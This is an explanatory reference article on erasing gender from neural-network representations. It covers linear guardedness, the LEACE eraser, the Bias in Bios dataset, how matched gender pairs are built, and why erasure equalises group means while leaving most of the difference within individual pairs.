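# After gender is erased from a representation, how alike are two inputs that differed only in gender?

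## What does it mean to erase gender from a representation?

Concept erasure methods edit the vectors inside a neural network so that nobody can read a chosen attribute of the input, such as a person's gender, from them. The field grew out of work on bias in language software. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which looked for a "gender subspace" in vectors that stand for single words. Researchers have since applied the methods to whole documents, photographs of faces and chest X-rays, but gender in English text is still the usual test case.

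### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. A representation is one of these lists, or vectors, taken from one layer or as the network's final embedding. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that erasure researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. A single coordinate rarely has an obvious meaning, but inputs with similar content tend to have points near one another.

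Some attributes correspond to a direction in this space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". If the difference is about the same for many such pairs, adding it to the vector for a feminine word gives roughly the vector for its masculine counterpart, and this shared difference is a concept direction for gender. With current language models, researchers usually find the direction by averaging the representations of two groups of inputs, such as texts about men and texts about women, and subtracting one average from the other.

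The pattern is less regular than the king-and-queen example suggests. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Some concepts also have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Studies have used "gender" to mean different things, including the step from "king" to "queen" in one and stereotypes about nurses in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. This also applies to every result about erasing gender.

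To find out whether an attribute is present in a representation, researchers train a probe, which is a classifier that predicts the attribute from the vector. They take inputs whose attribute they already know, fit the probe on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and picks a label according to whether the sum passes a threshold, which divides the space in two with a flat boundary. High accuracy shows that the kind of probe used can extract the information. As Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, it does not show that the network uses the information, and a flexible nonlinear probe may owe part of its accuracy to memorising surface patterns. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, since a different kind of probe might succeed.

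### What a projection does

The simplest erasers are projections, which flatten the space along a direction. Suppose a network represents each sentence by two numbers, an east–west position and a north–south position, and that four sentences have the following positions.

| Sentence | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| He is a surgeon | (1, 2.0) | (0, 2.0) |
| She is a surgeon | (−1, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) |
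| He is a nurse | (1, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| She is a nurse | (−1, 1.0) | (0, 1.0) |

In this invented example, the "he" sentences average (1, 1.3) and the "she" sentences average (−1, 1.3), so the gender direction lies along the first axis. A linear probe whose boundary is where the first coordinate is zero classifies all four sentences correctly. The projection sets every sentence's first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Every point then lies on the probe's boundary, so the probe can no longer separate the "he" sentences from the "she" sentences.

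If *u* is a vector of length one along the gender direction, the projection replaces a vector *x* with *x* − (*u*·*x*)*u*, where *u*·*x* measures how far *x* extends along *u*. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. This projection is orthogonal. In two dimensions, it moves each point along *u* to the closest point on a line at a right angle to *u*. An oblique projection also moves points along *u*, but the line they land on is not at a right angle to *u*. Both kinds remove the same direction, but they leave the points in different places and so differ in how much they disturb everything else.

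### What erasure is for

An eraser should make a concept such as gender impossible to predict from a representation while leaving the rest of the representation unchanged. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the ideal as removing only the sensitive attribute "and nothing else". These goals conflict because networks rarely store attributes separately. Biographies of nurses, for example, are mostly about women, so the directions for profession and gender overlap. *MANCE* (2026) describes removing one without needlessly damaging the other as the central tension of the field.

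Fairness is the older motive for erasing gender. If the representations in a system that screens job applicants contain no information about gender, the system cannot base a decision on it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on large language models acting as recruiters. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates for otherwise matched candidates differed by up to 12% by race or gender. They then computed race and gender directions as differences of group means and moved each representation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The gap typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. Privacy is a related motive, since hospitals that share embeddings instead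 of X-rays may want the embeddings to omit some facts about the patient.

Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept, which a probe cannot establish. They remove the concept and measure how the model's performance changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to grammatical properties in BERT. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) cut the model's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet erasing that property did not harm word prediction, so the model was not using the information at that point even though it was present. If an eraser also damages other information, the effects of that damage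 will look like reliance on the concept.

### Linear guardedness

"Unpredictable" needs a definition, and the field has mostly settled on one that concerns linear predictors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called a set of representations linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the attribute more accurately than someone who always guesses the majority label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, the paper that introduced the eraser of that name, restated the condition in terms of loss, the penalty that a predictor pays for its errors. Representations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, one that ignores its input, under any convex loss. (Convex losses include the ones that people ordinarily use to train linear classifiers.)

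With the second definition comes an exact equivalence. Representations linearly guard gender if and only if the groups have equal means:

average of *r*(*x*) over "he" inputs = average of *r*(*x*) over "she" inputs,

where *r* is the eraser. Every linear score then has the same average in both groups. The four sentences above meet the condition after projection, since both groups average (0, 1.3). They also show that the two definitions can come apart. A cut at 1.8 on the surviving axis would still sort three of the four correctly, which beats guessing. But a linear probe trained to the optimum with the usual logistic loss would never find that cut; it would give all four sentences the same score.

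Equal means are a weaker condition than the word "erased" suggests. The guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that it does not automatically extend to new data. It also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from GloVe vectors in 2020, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The condition also applies only to the dataset as a whole, and the same paper warns that gender may remain predictable among the nurses alone even when it is guarded across all professions.

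### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of the evidence on erasing gender comes from the 397,340 English biographies collected in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). They cover twenty-eight occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. *Bias in Bios* drew them from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without the opening sentence that states it. The gender label comes from the pronouns in the text.

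Occupation and gender are strongly associated in these data, and classifiers learn the association. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set were women, and a classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Information about gender remained throughout the biographies, partly in words such as "husband" and "mother". On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance is 50%, classifiers could still predict the subject's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy.

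This makes the dataset well suited to testing erasers. Researchers typically run each biography through BERT, erase gender from the resulting vector, and train two classifiers on the result, one for gender and one for profession. The gender classifier should fail, while the profession classifier should still work. When Ravfogel and colleagues did this, profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's true professions also fell by about half, combined over all professions.

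The labels are binary. A biography counts as male or female because it uses "he" or "she", and people who use "they" or other pronouns do not appear. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed non-binary people about the harms that follow when English-language software treats gender this way, and argue that GloVe and BERT perpetuate those harms. An eraser fitted on these labels equalises two groups, and its test results don't show how it treats a biography written with "they". Even for the people the labels cover, a pronoun is a limited proxy for gender, because it records neither how someone presents themselves nor how closely a biography follows the conventions for writing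 about men or women.

That last omission matters in practice. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) trained occupation classifiers on these biographies and applied existing fairness methods, which aim to treat men and women equally as groups. The methods made treatment of the two groups more equal, but when deciding whether someone belonged to a male-dominated occupation, many of the resulting classifiers still favoured biographies written in a typically masculine style, so two women in the same job could fare differently.

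### Groups and pairs

Someone told that gender has been erased from a representation will probably expect individual sentences that differ only in gender, such as "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon", to have the same vector, or nearly the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues voiced a similar expectation about predictions, that a classifier should name the same occupation for a man and a woman with identical biographies. But when they removed first names and swapped the other gender words, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on how they represented the text.

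Two inputs constructed to be the same except for the concept form a matched pair, and subtracting one's representation from the other's gives the pair difference. Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have the same mean representation. Nonlinear erasers are designed to meet a stronger condition, that the groups have the same distribution of representations. Both conditions are defined on groups rather than on matched pairs.

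The four invented sentences show that two inputs in a pair can still differ after gender is erased. After the projection, "he is a surgeon" lies 0.4 north of "she is a surgeon", and "he is a nurse" lies 0.4 south of "she is a nurse". These differences cancel in the average, so the group means are exactly equal and the eraser fully meets its definition. In a real model, with hundreds of dimensions and hundreds of thousands of inputs, the remaining gaps within pairs might be negligible or large, and we can't tell which from equal means alone.

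## When do two inputs differ only in gender?

Before anyone can measure what an eraser does to matched pairs, someone has to make the pairs. Nobody has a complete list of the attributes of an actual sentence or photograph, so researchers edit whatever they take to carry gender and leave the rest alone. Consider an invented biography:

> Emily Carter graduated from Wellesley College, where she captained the softball team. She is now a surgeon, and her husband works at the same hospital.

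Wellesley is a women's college, and softball is a women's sport at American colleges. Both indicate Emily's gender without a pronoun or gendered noun, and the usual methods miss them.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swap pronouns and gendered nouns | she → he, her → his, husband → wife | Emily, Wellesley, softball |
| Swap them, except where they refer to a named person | husband → wife | Emily, she, her, Wellesley, softball |
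| Swap first names as well | Emily → Jacob, she → he, her → his, husband → wife | Wellesley, softball |
| Swap the first name only | Emily → Jacob | she, her, husband, Wellesley, softball |
| Fill a template | The whole text, which becomes "Emily is a surgeon" and "Jacob is a surgeon" | Nothing |

### Swapping words by rule

Rule-based swapping needs a two-way dictionary of gendered words. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) used one with pairs such as "he" and "she", "actor" and "actress", and "queen" and "king". The English pronoun "her" needs two entries, because it becomes "him" as an object and "his" as a possessive. A dictionary alone also mismatches names and gendered words, so that Emily is called "he" and "Queen Elizabeth" becomes "King Elizabeth". To prevent this, the paper adds a rule that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as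 a proper name. The rule keeps the text consistent, but it defeats the purpose of the swap in a biography of Emily, because she remains a woman while her unnamed husband becomes a wife.

*It's All in the Name* (2019) also swaps first names. It pairs each name with one of the other gender that is about as common and as specific to one gender in US Social Security records, as *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) explains. *Counter-GAP* (2023) instead exchanges names that already occur in the same passage, so that no name looks out of place. This exchange only works for passages that mention both men and women.

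Dictionary swaps mostly produce correct English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 swapped sentences that were checked (4.4%), mostly because a pronoun clashed with a name. But a correct sentence can still carry traces of the original gender. "Jacob Carter graduated from Wellesley College" is good English, though Wellesley does not admit men. If the original text mentions a husband, changing "husband" to "wife" alters a second person's gender, while keeping it makes Jacob a man married to a man. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) call the gender-swapped versions of the Bias in Bios biographies flawed for a similar reason, since the swap leaves other factors that correlate with gender unchanged. They edit the representation instead of the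 text. However, turning an edited representation back into words, as in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), can change the description of someone's work along with the pronouns.

### Names carry more than gender

Résumés seldom contain pronouns, so researchers who study hiring usually vary the name. They took the method from audit studies, in which experimenters send employers applications that differ in one respect. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from 2004, in which résumés randomly assigned white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those assigned Black-sounding names.

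In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) built résumé pairs for language models that screen applicants. They started from résumés without names and added the surname Williams and a first name from one of four lists of 100, for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Because real résumés reveal gender and race in more places than the name, they also had a language model add awards, clubs and volunteering that fitted each person's background. These additions strengthen the signal of gender and race, but they also make the two applicants differ in experience.

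Swapping only the name doesn't isolate gender either, because names also suggest age, ethnicity and class. American parents favoured Nancy in the 1940s and Joshua in the 1980s, so replacing Nancy with Josh makes an applicant seem decades younger. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names associated with Black Americans led people to form beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record.

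Researchers can control for some of this. Seshadri and colleagues also swapped names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another, and matched the names by how often they appear in the Pile, a large collection of training text. These swaps give a baseline for how much a model reacts to any change of name. The baseline matters because some of their models reacted about as strongly to edits unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones. Distances between representations need a similar baseline. The distance between the vectors for Emily and Jacob means little until one knows the distance between the vectors for Emily and Hannah.

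### Templates

Templates avoid the problem of "Wellesley" and "softball" by leaving such words out. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote eleven sentence templates with a gap for a person, seven of which also have a gap for an emotion word. The person is one of forty first names or one of twenty noun phrases, such as "my daughter" and "my son". Filling the gaps gave 8,640 sentences, which they named the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They used these sentences to test whether 219 systems that score the emotional intensity of text would give "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" the same score.

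Each noun phrase has an obvious counterpart, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad could compare those sentences one by one. (The match is still imperfect, since "my wife" and "my husband" suggest different speakers.) Names have no such counterparts. Amanda, for example, could be paired with Alonzo or Adam. For names, they therefore compared the average score over all the women's names with the average over all the men's. Each list is half African American and half European American names, so race balances out. Because this method compares groups, it doesn't measure how far apart any two individual sentences are.

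Later datasets have longer and more varied sentences. *CausaLM* (2020) introduced an enriched corpus of 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. Each sentence has one counterpart that changes gender and one that changes race. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterpart is about Dan and the race counterpart is about Nia. Lemberger and Saillenfest extended that corpus in two versions. In one, mood is unrelated to gender. In the other, 80% of the joyful sentences but only 20% of the rest are about women. This creates a controlled version of associations found in real biographies, such as the one between nursing and women. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) put the original corpus's person words into English and German templates about professions.

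In many languages, changing the gender of a sentence takes more than a one-word swap. The German and Spanish templates in *Bias Beyond English* (2023) need other words changed to agree with the new noun, though the Chinese ones do not. Templates are also less realistic than natural text, though easier to control. "My son feels devastated" hardly resembles the biographies on which researchers usually fit erasers, so a small difference between paired templates may not mean a small difference between paired biographies.

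### Matching when no true pair exists

Images are harder to match than sentences because they have no pronoun to swap. An image generator can draw a scene twice from the same random starting point, with "man" in one prompt and "woman" in the other, but hair and clothes will also change, and the pose or background may too. Matching existing photographs is even harder. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) point out that even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 differ in style and stroke width, and that one can rarely match all such features across two images.

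They settle for approximate pairs. Given *n* images with one value of a concept and *n* with another, they compute the distance from every representation in the first group to every representation in the second. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, which mathematicians call a linear sum assignment problem. If the representations are *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and *e*′₁, …, *e*′ₙ, the solution is the pairing π that minimises

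‖*e*₁ − *e*′<sub>π(1)</sub>‖ + … + ‖*e*ₙ − *e*′<sub>π(n)</sub>‖.

Their concepts included age and the number of objects in an image, and the procedure would work the same way for gender. In the example of the four invented sentences about surgeons and nurses, before projection, pairing surgeon with surgeon and nurse with nurse gives a total distance of 4.08, and pairing each surgeon with a nurse gives 4.47, so the procedure finds the right pairs. If "she is a nurse" had been north of "she is a surgeon", it would have paired surgeons with nurses. The procedure therefore assumes, as Sonthalia and colleagues state, that distance between representations reflects similarity in everything other than the concept.

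Judging an eraser by these approximate pairs can make men's and women's representations look more alike than they are, because the procedure chooses pairs to minimize their total distance. If the data contain the true pairs, their total distance is at least as large as the total the procedure finds. Approximate pairs can also make the representations look less alike than they are. In a dataset with few female surgeons, the procedure must pair some male surgeons with women in other jobs, which adds differences that have little to do with gender.

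### Can gender change while everything else stays fixed?

Some scholars of law and philosophy doubt that two inputs could differ only in gender, even in principle. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticised the standard test for racial discrimination, which treats race like a drug that an experimenter could give to one of two otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann argued that calling an act discriminatory means judging it as well as describing it, which requires an account of what a category such as race is and what fair treatment would be.

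Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extended the argument to sex. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to competitive departments. In a causal analysis, sex is treated as a cause of department choice, and both are treated as causes of admission. The analyst then asks what would happen if an applicant's sex changed but the department did not. This requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can be altered without disturbing the others.

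Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex is modular. On their account, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, not a separate effect of it. They compare this to belief in the resurrection, which is part of what Catholicism is rather than a cause or effect of it. They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants because they have attached earlobes. This would be irrational, but it would not be wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. For Emily's biography, this implies that Wellesley and softball are part of what makes it a woman's biography, so an edited version that keeps them has changed only part of her gender.

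Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise another problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. On one standard theory, what would have happened if Emily had been a man depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is a man. But there is no neutral standard for ranking worlds by similarity. Emily's male counterpart, Jacob, might attend Wellesley, a women's college, in one of these worlds, and go to a mixed college and play baseball in another. Different rankings can therefore give contradictory answers.

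A common reply is to claim less. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, observes that the 2004 résumé experiment changed a name, which employers read as a signal of race, and not anyone's race. It did not need to establish how an applicant's whole life would have gone otherwise. Which signals count as signals of race is partly a sociological and moral question, but the test is sound. Another version of this reply, that the experiment changes the employer's perception of race, is harder to defend. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about class or criminal record, so researchers must decide whether to count those beliefs as part of the perception. They accept that tests of discrimination are possible, but want researchers to state and defend such choices.

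Mossé and colleagues offer a way to state them. They treat race or gender as a high-level variable made up of lower-level attributes, much as red is made up of crimson, scarlet and other shades. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, yet its being red can still cause a trained bird to peck at it. A researcher can likewise list the attributes that make up gender and check whether different ways of changing them have roughly the same effect. If swapping pronouns, names and nouns all shift a model's output similarly, one can speak of the effect of gender. If they don't, the result belongs to the particular swap. (*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) takes another route, using a kind of counterfactual that does not assume modularity.)

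The narrower claim is easy to defend for a neural network. Both sentences exist and the network computes a vector for each, so we can measure the difference between the vectors without a theory of possible worlds. The objection applies to saying that the texts differ only in gender, rather than in three words, because that description depends on a contested view of what gender includes. For example, a network could give "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon" identical vectors and still respond to "Wellesley", the name of a women's college.

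### Surface swaps and propagated changes

A surface swap changes the words that mark gender and keeps the rest of the text. A propagated change also alters whatever gender influences, such as the choice of college, sport or career. For example, if a text about a woman who graduated from Wellesley, a women's college, is changed to be about a man named Jacob, a surface swap keeps Wellesley, but a propagated change would probably replace it.

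Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built pairs of the propagated kind in *LIBERTy*. For job applications, they wrote down a causal model in which gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect how well qualified the applicant is. To make a pair, they changed the gender and recomputed everything that depends on it, while keeping the random factors the same. GPT-4o then wrote both personal statements from the same outline and background details. The resulting 998 pairs of applications cover changes to gender and other attributes. The causal model draws on US labour statistics but is a hypothesis, so the pairs are correct only relative to it.

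The method that works best for one kind of pair may not work best for the other. Toker and colleagues compared ways of estimating how a change in a concept affects a model's prediction. In earlier work on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, asking a language model to rewrite the text had worked better than matching it to a similar existing text. On the propagated pairs, matching worked better. For the job applications, rewriting had an average error of 0.52, where zero is perfect, and the best matching method had 0.35. That method measured similarity with a network trained on the task. Matching with general-purpose representations did little better than rewriting, at 0.50.

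If an eraser maps "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon" to the same vector, the only information lost is gender. Doing the same to a propagated pair would also remove differences in education and work experience, which an employer has reason to keep.

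## Does linear erasure make the two representations nearly identical?

Linear erasure does not, in general, make the two representations nearly identical. It removes the shift that all the pairs share but leaves almost all of the difference specific to each pair. How close the two vectors end up therefore depends on how large the shared shift was compared with the pair's own difference.

LEACE is the best eraser to examine because it makes the group means exactly equal with the smallest possible edit. Its algebra is also simple enough to work out what happens to a single pair.

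### How LEACE edits a vector

To fit LEACE, a researcher takes a set of representations with gender labels and computes their overall mean, the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and their covariance matrix. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how closely each pair of coordinates varies together. LEACE then edits a vector *x* in four steps.

1. Centre it, by subtracting the overall mean *μ*.
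2. Whiten it, by multiplying by a matrix *W*. This stretches some directions and squeezes others until the data vary equally in all of them and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Project it at a right angle, removing its component along the one whitened direction that covaries with gender.
4. Unwhiten it, by undoing the stretching, and add the mean back.

In one line,

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

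Here *W* is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, *W*⁺ reverses *W*, and *P* keeps only the component along the whitened gender direction. The formula subtracts the part to remove from the original vector, which gives the same result as the four steps.

With only two groups the formula simplifies. The covariance with gender then points along *δ*, the mean of the "he" vectors minus the mean of the "she" vectors, and

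*r*(*x*) = *x* − *k*(*x* − *μ*)*δ*, where *k*(*v*) = (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*) / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*).

Every vector moves along *δ*, and *k* determines how far. An orthogonal projection sets this distance using only the vector's component along *δ*. LEACE also uses coordinates correlated with that component, which makes its projection oblique.

The four points below come from an example in *LEACE*. The sentences are only labels, to make the points easier to follow.

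| Sentence | Before | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a surgeon | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| She is a surgeon | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| He is a nurse | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| She is a nurse | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first coordinate stands for the job. The second is the job plus 1 for "he" or minus 1 for "she". Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, so it discards the second copy of the job along with gender. LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore that copy. The points move a mean squared distance of 2 under orthogonal projection and 1 under LEACE.

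Both erasers make the two surgeon vectors identical to each other, and do the same for the two nurse vectors, because "he" minus "she" is (0, 2) for both pairs. The difference is unlikely to be so consistent across real pairs.

### Why equal means defeat linear predictors

Equal group means guarantee linear guardedness. For any linear predictor and any convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. Because the predictor is linear, the group's average score is the score of its mean vector. If the two groups have the same mean vector, they have the same average score, and a constant predictor that always gave that score would do at least as well.

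Conversely, suppose the group means differ in some coordinate. If we add a small weight on that coordinate to the best constant predictor under logistic loss, the loss initially changes at a rate proportional to the difference in means. A small enough weight with the right sign therefore lowers the loss, so the constant predictor was not the best linear predictor and the representations did not guard gender.

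The guarantee has little to do with pairs because the first half of the proof replaces every vector with the mean of its group, and the proof doesn't use the positions of individual vectors after that.

### Why the edit is as small as possible

Many maps give the groups equal means. Sending every input to the same point would do so and make every pair identical, but it would also erase everything else in the representation. Among all affine maps (those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant) that equalise the means, LEACE has the smallest mean squared distance between the old vectors and the new ones.

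The reason is easiest to see after whitening, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and makes the coordinates uncorrelated with one another. We can choose the whitened axes so that the first is the gender direction and only the first coordinate is correlated with gender. Each original coordinate, once centred, is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. Its erased version must also be a weighted sum, with a weight of zero on the first coordinate, or it would still covary with gender. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The error is smallest when the first weight is set to zero and the others are left alone, which is what LEACE does. This argument applies to each original coordinate separately, so the answer is the same even if some coordinates count for more than others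 in measuring distance.

This criterion keeps each vector as close as possible to its original position. It does not depend on how inputs are paired, and if anything it works against bringing the two vectors in a pair together, because differences between them that are not due to the average effect of gender mostly remain.

*LEACE* also describes a version for when each input's label is known at the time of the edit. It subtracts the mean of the input's own group and adds the overall mean, so every "he" vector moves by one fixed amount and every "she" vector by another. The edit is even smaller on average.

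### What remains of a pair difference

Suppose that a researcher fits LEACE on a set of matched pairs. Write *d*ᵢ for the difference between the "he" and "she" vectors of pair *i*, and *m* for the average of these differences. Each pair difference then splits into two parts,

*d*ᵢ = *m* + *e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the deviation peculiar to that pair. By construction the deviations average to zero.

Each pair contributes one vector to each group, so the difference between the group means is exactly *m*. In the two-group formula, *δ* is therefore equal to *m*. Subtracting one erased vector from the other cancels the overall mean and leaves

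*d*ᵢ − *k*(*d*ᵢ)*m* = *e*ᵢ − *k*(*e*ᵢ)*m*,

because *k*(*m*) = 1. The average pair difference has gone completely. The deviation survives, apart from an adjustment along the single direction *m*. (If the researcher fits LEACE on unpaired text instead, as is usual, *δ* need not equal *m*, and part of the average can survive too.)

Suppose two pairs of vectors have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), so the vectors in each pair are 5 apart. The average difference is (3, 0), and the deviations from it are (0, 4) and (0, −4), both at right angles to the average. An orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves differences of (0, 4) and (0, −4). The group means are now equal, but the distance within each pair has fallen only from 5 to 4, or by 20%.

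LEACE gives the same result as orthogonal projection when the data vary equally in every direction. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for standardised data, where whitening changes nothing and LEACE reduces to projecting out the difference of means. In other data, the adjustment usually leaves some difference along *m*. If *k*(*e*ᵢ) were 0.5 in the example, the final distance would be about 4.3, and for larger values it can exceed the original 5. The version that uses labels leaves *e*ᵢ, so the distance here would be 4 whatever the shape of the data. However, this smaller edit does not always bring pairs closer than orthogonal projection does. If another pair differed by (5, 0) and the average difference was (3, 0), orthogonal projection would make its members coincide, while the version with labels would leave them 2 apart.

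The right angle in the example is a reasonable approximation. In BERT's 768 dimensions, there are 767 directions perpendicular to *m*, and a deviation unrelated to *m* lies almost entirely among them. Small differences in those directions can also add up to a large deviation. A difference of about 0.14 in each of the 767 gives the deviation a length of 4. *LEACE* tested the method on the Bias in Bios biographies and found that erasing one direction was enough to reduce a linear gender classifier to chance. Pairs could still differ in the rest of the space.

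### How much of the distance lies in the average?

The relative shrinkage of a pair is the fraction by which erasure reduces the distance between its members:

1 − (distance after) / (distance before).

Shrinkage is the fraction by which erasure reduces the distance between the two vectors. It is 0 if the distance is unchanged and 1 if the vectors become identical. For an orthogonal projection, the shrinkage is 1 − √(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the pair's squared distance that lies along the average pair difference.

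| Share of squared distance along the average | Relative shrinkage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 36% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 90% |

The square root makes large reductions in distance hard to achieve. If the average difference accounts for half of the squared distance, erasing it brings the vectors only 29% closer. To cut the distance to a tenth, it must account for 99%. The invented sentences at the start of this reference were an easy case because the average dominated their pair differences, (2, 0.4) and (2, −0.4), so erasing it reduced the distance by 80%.

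If every pair differed by the same shift, all the deviations would be zero and LEACE would make every pair identical. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, bases a nonlinear eraser on a milder form of this assumption, reasoning that language models often encode a concept as a single direction. But a concept can have a clear direction even when the shift varies from pair to pair. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) match along the first axis, and a probe could reliably read gender from it, although most of each pair's squared distance lies along the second.

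Relative shrinkage measures how much closer the two vectors have moved, not how close they are. Two long biographies that differ in one pronoun may have similar vectors before erasure. Shrinking the distance between them by 5% would leave them similar, but erasure would have contributed little to that similarity. If a pair starts far apart, the distance can shrink by half and still be larger than the distance between two unrelated texts.

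### A direct test in BERT

Billa (2026) measured relative shrinkage directly in an appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a paper mainly about which layers of a network change during further training. Billa used LEACE to erase a concept from BERT at each of its 12 layers and compared the distances within matched pairs, also called minimal pairs, before and after erasure. The concepts were negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), but not gender. The appendix gives the following results for four of the layers.

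| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

As a control, Billa erased random directions that held a comparable amount of the vectors' energy, or squared length. This changed the distances by less than 1% on average, mostly by increasing them very slightly. So the shrinkage under LEACE reflects the concept, and it tends to be larger in later layers. But it is still small, because even where the distance shrank most, for negation at layer 11, the two vectors kept 90% of it.

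Under an orthogonal projection, a 9.9% reduction in the distance within a pair would mean that the erased direction held about 19% of the squared distance. That is far more than the 0.13% that an average direction out of 768 would hold, but it leaves more than 80% in the other directions. A concept can therefore have a strong direction while its pairs stay apart after that direction is erased.

Billa took the labels from existing datasets and does not explain how the pairs were made. The sentiment data, for example, come from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that are not in matched pairs. If the paired sentences differed in more than the concept, the extra differences would count as deviations and make the shrinkage look smaller. The appendix is also unclear about whether Billa fitted LEACE on the pairs themselves. If not, some of the average pair difference may also have remained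 after erasure. Billa describes the analysis as supporting evidence rather than one of the paper's contributions.

Erasure can also affect a model's behavior even when it brings the pairs only slightly closer. At layer 6, erasing negation brought the pairs only 3% closer but cut BERT's accuracy on one inference test from 59% to 45.7%.

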